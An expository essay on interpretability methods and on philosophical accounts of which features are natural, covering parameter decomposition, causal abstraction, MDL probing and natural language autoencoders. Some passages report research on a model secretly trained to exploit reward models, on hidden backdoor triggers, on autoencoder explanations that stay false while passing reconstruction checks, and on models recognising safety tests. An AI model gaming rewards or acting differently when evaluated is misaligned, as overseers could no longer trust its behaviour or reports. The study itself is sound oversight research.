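A decomposition could also be a lookup table, with a separate set of weights for each input that gives the right output for that input and is marked as unused for all others. VPD excludes this by requiring the output to stay the same whatever strengths the unused pieces are given. The decomposition it produced only partly meets this requirement. After 20 steps of searching for damaging strengths, the model's predictions had shifted by a KL divergence of 0.83, where 0 means no change, and after 320 steps they had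 shifted by 40. Full robustness isn't the goal, because a thorough search can exploit harmless interference between features, but Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough.

One of their examples shows what can go wrong without this requirement. After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" as the next word with probability 0.586. The researchers looked for the smallest set of pieces behind this prediction, once with the search for damaging strengths and once without.

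| Strength of the other pieces | Probability of "her" with 6 pieces | Probability of "her" with 150 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Most damaging found | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six-piece explanation is short and easy to read. One path carries the information that a princess is female, and another makes pronouns like "her" more likely after the verb "lost". The explanation predicts "her" better than the full network does, because it leaves out the computation that supports other words. It would pass the usual test, which switches off the rest of the network.

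The researchers concede that the length of the weights in use is only a proxy for the length of the computation, and that they lack a general measure of how simple a piece is. But in a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they call the approach more or less ready for models that people care about. The amount of computation it requires is still an obstacle. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, by Vigouroux and Sharkey, reduces it by decomposing only the parts that process chosen inputs and leaving everything else in one large component. Mechanisms that span several layers need a further step, because each piece lies in a single matrix. *Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* groups pieces whose importance rises and falls together, though the evidence for this method so far comes from synthetic models.

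### Sparser networks and shorter proofs

Another option is to train a network that is easier to analyze. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on computer code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. For simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they then searched for the smallest part of the network that could still perform the task. These parts were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with a similar loss. In the quotation-mark task, one neuron detected quotation marks, another distinguished single from double, and an attention step carried the answer forward.

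Here the researchers restrict the network rather than the description, so a short explanation no longer has to ignore most of the weights. But such networks take far more computation to train to the same performance. An ordinary network may also do the same task differently, so an explanation of the sparse network may not apply to it.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) test explanations of small transformers by using them to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy. The transformers pick the largest of several numbers. Running a network on every input always proves such a bound, but for four numbers between 0 and 63 this means 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million. A researcher who understands how the network works can write a proof that covers many inputs in one step. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs seemed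 to require more understanding, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

This test penalizes two of the trivial solutions directly. A lookup table leads to a very long proof, and a vacuous description proves only that the accuracy is at least zero. The integral in the modular-addition network also does well on this test, because it let Yip and colleagues set limits on the neurons' behavior without checking every input. But small unexplained errors add up from step to step, so the limits become too loose to be useful as networks grow, and no one has come close to such a proof for a large language model.

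### When any algorithm fits any network

Most causal tests are less demanding than a proof. Researchers change something inside the network and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. SAEs with nearly fixed random directions have done as well as trained SAEs at causal editing, and a theorem shows a more fundamental problem with these tests.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) provides the usual theory behind these tests. An algorithm describes a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. For example, the sentence "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. To test it, researchers take the variable's value from one sentence,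 insert it into the network's activation for another, and check whether the network now outputs the name the algorithm would output. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the two match.

To find the variable, the researchers first train a reversible function, the alignment map, that rewrites the activation in new coordinates and reserves some of them for the variable. They exchange those coordinates, then run the map backward to get an ordinary activation. Most studies allow only linear maps, but the theory doesn't require this.

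Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction any algorithm for a task matches any network that satisfies five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
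- The network solves the task.

The assumptions are mild, and they are enough because the map can act as a lookup table. Since every input has its own activation, the map can assign each activation the value that the algorithm's variable should have. Exchanging coordinates then creates a combination that no ordinary input produces. The map can send that combination to an unused activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires, so the network passes the test using answers already contained in the map.

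Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments, because the theorem shows that such a map is possible but not that training will find it. In one experiment, a small network decided whether two pairs of vectors were alike, meaning that the vectors matched in both pairs or in neither. The algorithm's variables seemed to fade by the third layer when the maps were linear, but accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer when they were nonlinear, so the variables' apparent location had depended on the map. Even with random weights, the network reached more than 80% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

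They then tested the algorithm for sentences like the one about Juana on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Nonlinear maps aligned it perfectly with randomly initialized models of every size. The maps also aligned it with the two smallest trained models, which cannot do the task. These scores come from held-out sentences, so the maps had not simply memorized their training examples. In the first experiment, an algorithm that copies the first vector was an exception to the pattern and stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps.

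A perfect score may therefore reflect what the map has learned and not what the network does. Using only linear maps avoids this problem, but it assumes, at least for the variables being tested, the linear claim that Smith questions. If the network stores a variable nonlinearly, a linear map will miss it.

### Charging for the map

Researchers had faced a similar problem with probes, small classifiers trained to predict a property such as a word's part of speech from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn the property by itself, so high accuracy doesn't show that the network represents it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the length of a code for the labels. A sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits a first batch of labels in full,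 and both train the same probe on it. They use the probe's predictions to encode the next batch in fewer bits, retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat. The total length includes the extra bits sent while the probe is still learning, as in the experiment with colored digits.

Suppose each of 1,000 words has a random one-bit label. A probe can memorize the labels and reach perfect accuracy, but the sender has to transmit all 1,000 bits first. If the labels instead reflect a real property that the probe can learn from 50 examples and then predict with 99% accuracy, the total is 50 + 950 × H(0.01), or about 127 bits. Voita and Titov found this kind of gap in practice. Probes could be about as accurate on random labels as on real ones, but the random labels required a much longer code.

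The same penalty could apply to alignment maps, and Sutter and colleagues' results suggest that it would help. For the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, including the start. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and a linear map came close only once the model was fully trained. Near-perfect alignment with a random network therefore requires a more complex map, and accuracy alone does not measure that complexity.

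However, the code length depends on the kind of probe or map, much as the length of a program depends on the programming language. A property stored on a circle may have a long code under a linear probe but a short one under a probe that measures angles. Sutter and colleagues note that the earlier debate never settled how to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity. A short code shows only that the property is easy to read from the activations. Testing whether the network uses it requires an intervention, and the researcher then has to decide which maps to allow.

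## Arguments for restricting the search to natural features

Researchers can learn little from compression or intervention unless they first restrict the features, codes or alignment maps they consider. There are four arguments for such a restriction: people have to understand the result, some properties may be more natural than others no matter who describes them, natural features may support better predictions, and the network itself may use some features and not others.

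Two objections come up repeatedly. The first is that the restriction is circular if "natural" only means "easy for people to interpret", because a search limited to natural features will then return interpretable ones whether or not it compresses anything. The second is that networks may have concepts that people lack, which a search limited to familiar concepts would miss.

### Describing the parts and explaining what they mean

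The argument from human understanding is most explicit in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, which divides the length of an explanation in two. Let M be one way of dividing a network into parts. Its representation complexity R(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the parts and how they connect. Its interpretation complexity I(M) is the number of bits needed to explain what the parts mean to a person. The total is the compositional description length:

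L(M) = R(M) + I(M)

A computer can calculate R(M), but I(M) depends on the reader.

The paper calculates R(M) for a small classifier that identifies an animal and its color from 64 inputs. Each parameter takes 8 bits, and each box or wire in a diagram of the network takes 16. Treating the whole classifier as one block takes 2,096 bits. Dividing it into an animal part and a color part that both read from a shared component takes 1,824. Cutting the color part's link to that component reduces the total to 1,744 without changing what the classifier does.

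A change like this is called a compressive refinement if it keeps the network's behavior the same and doesn't increase R. The *parsimony criterion* states when a compressive refinement from M to M′ also keeps the total from rising:

R(M) − R(M′) ≥ I(M′) − I(M)

A refinement must save at least as many bits in describing the parts as it adds in explaining them. Cutting the link in the example saves 80 bits, so the new parts can take up to 80 more bits to explain, or about five words from a vocabulary of 50,000. The explanation should not get longer in this case, because the color part no longer involves animals. But another refinement could replace parts that match familiar concepts with nonlinear ones that take fewer bits to describe and many more to explain.

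### The assumption behind the guarantee

The paper then gives a condition under which every compressive refinement meets the criterion. The code for the parts must be *comonotonic*, which means that a division with a shorter or equal code is never harder to interpret. If R(M′) ≤ R(M), then I(M′) ≤ I(M). The proof takes two lines:

1. A compressive refinement has R(M′) ≤ R(M), so the left side of the criterion is at least zero.
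2. By the assumption, I(M′) ≤ I(M), so the right side is at most zero.

The argument depends almost entirely on its assumption. The assumption implies that a division that is harder to interpret always has a longer code, and that divisions with equally long codes are equally easy to interpret. Ordinary codes don't have this property, because a part that mixes unrelated features can take exactly as many bits as one that doesn't. The paper acknowledges that the code in its example isn't comonotonic.

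To build a code guaranteed to give the most interpretable division the shortest description, a researcher would have to rank every possible division by how easy it is to interpret, and could then choose the best one without counting bits. The circularity objection therefore holds against the exact guarantee.

This objection is less damaging to an approximate version. The paper suggests giving shorter codes to parts with properties that tend to make them interpretable, such as sparsity, few dimensions or a hierarchy. People can check on a few hundred parts whether those properties help, and a computer can then use them as criteria for millions more. Compression would still be useful, since people couldn't inspect that many parts. But the guarantee would become a rule of thumb. Absorption is a known exception to it, because it makes a code sparser but its latents more misleading.

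### Hoping that networks are understandable

The paper bases its expectation that short codes and easy interpretation go together on explanatory optimism, a conjecture from *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The weak form of the conjecture is that people can understand most of the important behavior of a system that has learned to explain its data, at least up to some level of complexity. The argument for it is that training data inherit regularities from the world, a network must learn some of these regularities to do well on new data, and people use many of the same ones.

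This makes some overlap likely, but it doesn't show how much. *A Mathematical Philosophy* also argues that mechanistic interpretability is intractable if explanatory optimism is false. That gives researchers a reason to hope the conjecture is true, but it isn't evidence for it. If the conjecture is false, their work would fail whether or not they assumed it, but assuming it could also lead them to accept a readable explanation of a network that has no accurate readable explanation.

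The formal results in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* don't depend on explanatory optimism. For readers who don't want to assume it, the paper suggests a *luckiness function*, which gives shorter codes to the hypotheses a researcher hopes are right. If those hypotheses are wrong, the code is longer than necessary, but the usual worst-case limits on its length still hold.

Those limits apply to the number of bits, not to how well people understand the result. A researcher who hopes for a sparse, readable description will notice if the network has no sparse description, because the code will be long. But if the network has a sparse description that nobody can read, the code will still be short, so its length won't reveal the problem.

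Explanatory optimism also doesn't require people to know the concepts already. *A Mathematical Philosophy* accepts that networks often rely on concepts that aren't obvious to humans, and a later paper in the same series proposes teaching people "machine concepts". People only have to learn a concept once. If a new concept takes 1,000 bits to explain and then appears in a million explanations, it adds only a thousandth of a bit to each. A search for features that people *could* learn would therefore miss much less than a search for features they already know, though it would still miss anything beyond human understanding.

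### Forcing the code to be English

Another way to make a code understandable is to require it to be written in English. Anthropic's researchers did this in 2026 with natural language autoencoders, although they don't present them as an answer to the problem of comonotonic codes. In the system that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe, two adapted copies of a language model work together. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a text z of less than 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimizes the average of

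‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. There is no dictionary of latents to label afterward, because the code is already text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this loss doesn't require the text to be readable or even related to the activation. They therefore begin with a warm start, training both copies on summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's language model, and then penalize the verbalizer for drifting from the style it has learned. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving, which is unusually direct evidence that compression alone doesn't select features natural to humans.

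With these restrictions, the method found things that SAEs missed. In one test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had secretly trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the root cause of the model's behavior without seeing the training data. SAEs didn't reliably help. They had latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. A sentence can express a combination of ideas that has no entry in the dictionary.

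The researchers also list serious limitations:

- The explanations contain many false claims about the text the model was reading. Claims about its general theme are more reliable than claims about details.
- The verbalizer is itself a language model, so it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain.
- Some information may be impossible to express in words, such as the trigger of a hidden backdoor.
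- Writing up to 500 tokens for every activation becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens of text.

### Readable text can still be false

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can show whether the text means what it appears to mean. Let σ be any reversible rule for rewriting texts, such as swapping "Korean" and "Japanese" wherever they occur. Write AV for the verbalizer. If the verbalizer applies σ to everything it writes, and the reconstructor undoes σ before reading, the two changes cancel:

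(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

Every activation is still reconstructed exactly, but a person reading the text would now think that Korean passages were Japanese. Denamganaï relates this to Lewis's work on signaling, in which a signal means whatever its sender and receiver have settled on. The problem also resembles the choice between "green" and "grue", although Denamganaï doesn't make that comparison. Both vocabularies can record the same facts, so recording them successfully can't show which one people should use.

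The penalty for drifting from the warm start rules out many of these rewritings, because most would produce gibberish. It does much less to prevent swapping two words that fit equally well in the same sentences. The penalty therefore favors fluent English but does not directly favor true statements over false ones.

Trained systems don't seem to rely heavily on secret codes. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations and translated them into French, the reconstruction got only slightly worse. False explanations are a bigger problem. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, and gave one a warm start with deliberately false summaries. By the end of training, the autoencoder started on false summaries explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for the ordinary one. A language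 model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary one.

The ordinary autoencoder's claims also became less truthful as its reconstructions improved. During the main stage of training, its explained variance rose from 61% to 70% while the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6%. In Anthropic's larger systems, the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. Reconstruction may improve without more truthful claims partly because most of the useful information is in the last paragraph of each text, which quotes the latest token. An autoencoder that Zhang and Turner trained to write only that paragraph still explained 67% of the variance.

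Compression removed one kind of nonsense. When a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage was added to every summary in the warm start, training eliminated it within 100 steps. A sentence that never changes uses up space and carries no information about the activation. False claims can survive because they carry such information. For a passage about Korean historical records, one autoencoder named a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The claim was false, but it pointed the reconstructor toward Korean history.

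Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, center their criticism on this distinction, arguing that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation without correctly describing what the activation does. Denamganaï's experiments support them. Readers used evidence about a conversation to pick its true summary from a set of candidates. A score of 0% meant the evidence helped no more than evidence from an unrelated conversation, and 100% meant the reader always ranked the true summary first. For Qwen, readers scored 58–74% when the false candidates came from other conversations. When the false candidates differed from the true summary in only one or two claims, a language model scored 12% when reading the explanation and at least 92% when reading the conversation itself.

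In a second experiment, the task was to determine whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. A simple linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the explanations never mentioned the hint. Requiring English text thus excluded information that was easy to read by other means.

### Is "Arabic text" a natural property?

Lewis restricted the vocabulary because he thought that some properties are perfectly natural whatever anyone thinks of them, and that physicists are gradually discovering which ones. If so, the restriction isn't circular, because a property can be natural without being easy to interpret. It also allows for natural properties that nobody has thought of yet.

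It is hard to connect perfectly natural properties, such as mass and charge, to anything a language model might represent. Lewis's measure of degrees of naturalness is supposed to make this connection by ranking properties by the length of their shortest definition in perfectly natural terms. Philosophers don't seem to have applied the measure to the features of neural networks, but "Arabic text" is a good test case.

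A definition of "Arabic text or an HTTP request" would normally have to include definitions of both, so it would be longer than either. The mixture would then count as less natural than its parts, as interpretability researchers would want. But "text with an even number of characters" probably has a much shorter definition than "Arabic text", because the definition doesn't have to describe any script. It would therefore count as more natural, although it would be a much less useful feature to find in a language model.

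Names also pose a problem. In *Naturalness*, Dorr and Hawthorne consider the property of living in Oxford. If definitions can't contain names, there may be no definition that picks out Oxford, in which case the measure doesn't apply. If they can contain names, one could name an object made up of all the grue things in the world, which would give "grue" a short definition too and again allow Lewis's trivial one-word theory. Arabic raises the same problem because it is a particular language with a particular history. Defining it by the shapes of its letters avoids the problem but excludes Arabic written in Latin letters.

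### One word for several jobs

Dorr and Hawthorne list eleven things that Lewis wanted naturalness to do, including supplying simple definitions, explaining resemblance and making some properties easier to refer to. They take no side on whether natural properties exist. They think the useful question is how many of these jobs a single ranking of properties could do, and they find several conflicts. Some of these conflicts have close counterparts in dictionary learning, though Dorr and Hawthorne don't make that comparison.

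Natural properties are supposed to explain, among other things, why things resemble each other. If a property were more natural the less its instances could differ, narrowing a property would never make it less natural, and the most natural properties would be those that describe a thing completely. Applied to a dictionary, this rule would favor a separate latent for every activation, making the dictionary a lookup table.

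Suppose instead that a property is more natural when its instances must differ greatly from everything else. Then "A or B" can never be less natural than both A and B, because anything that has it differs from anything that lacks it in respect of A or B. This rule would accept "Arabic text or an HTTP request". Judging properties by the length of their definitions gives the opposite answer in both cases, so researchers who want "natural" features have to decide what they need naturalness for.

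Lewis also wanted the perfectly natural properties to be complete and independent of each other, but many different sets meet those two requirements. For example, the pair "Korean" and "legal" contains the same information as the pair "Korean" and "both Korean and legal, or neither", because anyone who knows whether a text has each property in the second pair can work out whether it is legal.

Compression alone can sometimes favor one such pair over the other. If "Korean" and "legal" are independent and each applies to 10% of texts, the original pair takes 2 × H(0.1) = 0.938 bits per text. The new property applies to 82% of texts, so the new pair takes H(0.1) + H(0.82) = 1.149 bits. The original pair has the shorter code because its features are rare. If each applied to half of all texts, both pairs would take 2 bits.

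### Natural for a science, a mind or a theory

If no single ranking of properties can serve every purpose, naturalness could depend on the purpose. Jonathan Schaffer, whom Dorr and Hawthorne cite, treats all the sciences, not only physics, as equally good guides to which properties are natural. This view favors "Arabic text" over a feature that combines Arabic with HTTP requests, because linguists study Arabic and computer scientists study HTTP requests, but nobody studies the two as one subject. However, it also means that the natural properties are no longer independent of each other, since facts about chemistry, for example, follow from facts about physics. A search limited to the vocabulary of existing sciences would also miss any property that scientists haven't discovered, such as the unknown chemistry that AlphaFold may use.

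Naturalness could instead be relative to human thought. Peter Gärdenfors defines a natural property as a convex region of a "conceptual space", in which similar things are close together. A region is convex if it contains every point between any two of its points. In the network's own activation space, every ReLU latent would pass this test, including mixed ones, because each is active on one side of a flat boundary, and such a region is always convex. The test excludes latents only if the space represents similarity as people see it, and it then also excludes concepts that people lack.

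People's judgments of similarity also change with context. Dorr and Hawthorne ask whether Bill Clinton is more like Albert Einstein or Fred Astaire, and they see no reason to expect a definite answer. Two researchers with different goals could likewise disagree about which features are natural to humans without either being mistaken.

A third option is to choose the vocabulary and the theory together, and to call a property natural if it appears in the best overall theory. For a neural network, this could mean the theory that best predicts the network's behavior. This approach doesn't need a list of natural features in advance, so it isn't circular, and it allows for unfamiliar concepts. But Dorr and Hawthorne raise a problem for the idea that natural properties are those that "figure in" the laws. The same law can usually be stated in many vocabularies, and it is hard to justify preferring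 one statement without a prior idea of which properties are natural. For example, a theory that describes a network in terms of "green" would make the same predictions as its translation into "grue" and "bleen".

It may not matter much which translation a researcher uses. Sider argues that it is better in itself to think in natural terms. Dorr and Hawthorne are more willing to accept that some *truths* are worth more than others. For example, knowing whether neutrinos have mass is worth more than knowing what is in a phone book. An unnatural vocabulary mostly makes the valuable truths harder to state and find. By that standard, an awkward dictionary is a practical nuisance that researchers could tolerate if it led to the right conclusions about the network.

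### Features that support predictions

One practical reason to care about naturalness is projectibility, Goodman's word for a property's ability to support predictions about new cases. An explanation of a network is most useful if it still holds for untested inputs.

Lewis thought that green is a better basis for prediction than grue because it is more natural, but Dorr and Hawthorne find few clues in his work about how naturalness is supposed to support prediction. They consider the proposal that reasonable people start with natural assignments of probability. This fails because treating every coin toss as fair and independent is a very natural assignment, yet someone who starts with it will still give heads a probability of one half after a coin has landed heads 20 times in a row.

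They find it more promising to start with a weighted average of many assignments, with more weight on the more natural ones. Suppose "the coin is fair" gets half the weight and the other half is spread evenly over all possible biases. After 20 heads in a row, the odds are about 50,000 to 1 against a fair coin, and the probability of another head is about 95%. Minimum description length works in much the same way, since a hypothesis with a code of L(H) bits in effect has a weight of 2^(−L(H)). On this view, naturalness affects where an investigation starts, but enough evidence can outweigh it.

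This version ranks whole probability assignments, not individual properties. Dorr and Hawthorne therefore see no direct way to infer that a property supports predictions from the fact that it is natural, and no reason to expect that only natural properties would do well on a measure of projectibility. A researcher who selects features by how well they predict new cases may find some that are unnatural in every other sense.

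Interpretability researchers have an advantage over the gemologist, who can't examine emeralds from after time t. If a latent seems to represent Korean text but has only been tested on news articles, a researcher can test it on Korean poetry the same day. A feature can pass this test whether or not anyone understands it, so the test isn't circular, but passing doesn't guarantee that anyone understands the feature, as the panda that a classifier labeled a gibbon suggests.

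The result also depends on which new cases the researcher chooses. A feature can work on new images from one source and fail on images from another, as color did in the experiment with digits. Projectibility is therefore relative to a range of inputs, and to choose that range, the researcher has to judge where the explanation needs to hold.

### Features that the network uses

The remaining justification is that an explanation of a network should describe the features the network uses. *A Mathematical Philosophy* argues that a network's own computations already explain its outputs, and that researchers should try to extract this explanation, which it calls the *ur-explanation*, instead of inventing a plausible story. Parameter decomposition is one attempt at this. A standard based on what the network uses doesn't refer to human concepts, so it isn't circular and doesn't exclude unfamiliar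 features.

The restriction also allows a test that is largely independent of the explanation. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature that seemed to represent Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the first feature had represented something other than Texas, the replacement would probably not have produced this answer.

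Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran similar tests by editing their text explanations. They rebuilt activations from the original and the edited text, and added the difference to the model's own activation. In a poem where Claude Opus 4.6 was going to rhyme with "rabbit", changing the explanation to mention a mouse changed the rhyme about half the time. In another test, the user asked for an odd number, but the model had been told that even numbers earned a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made the model much more likely to give an odd number, although the edit didn't name any number.

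Šekrst and Geld accept that these states affect the output but question what to call them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the second result as a change in the model's belief about the reward. But the same edit could instead have acted like a new instruction or changed a tendency to produce a certain kind of answer. The experiment shows that the direction affects the network's output, but it doesn't establish which human concept the direction matches.

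The same gap affects a more important claim, that a model can recognize a safety test without mentioning it. The explanations referred to testing more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often when researchers made the prompts more realistic. Adding an internal signal associated with being tested also increased these references. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial-looking prompts or a benchmark's format would change in the same way. Prompts that look artificial but clearly aren't tests could help distinguish these possibilities.

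Testing whether the network uses a feature also requires restrictions. Without a limit on the alignment map, almost any algorithm can be made to match almost any network, so researchers have to decide which ways of reading activations to allow. They also need candidate features to test, which usually come from a method that compresses. But restrictions on how candidates are found are easier to justify, because a candidate that fails the intervention test can be discarded. Researchers can then try to understand a feature after the test, once they know the network uses it. If it matches no existing concept, they can still describe when it is active and what it does, and give it a new name.
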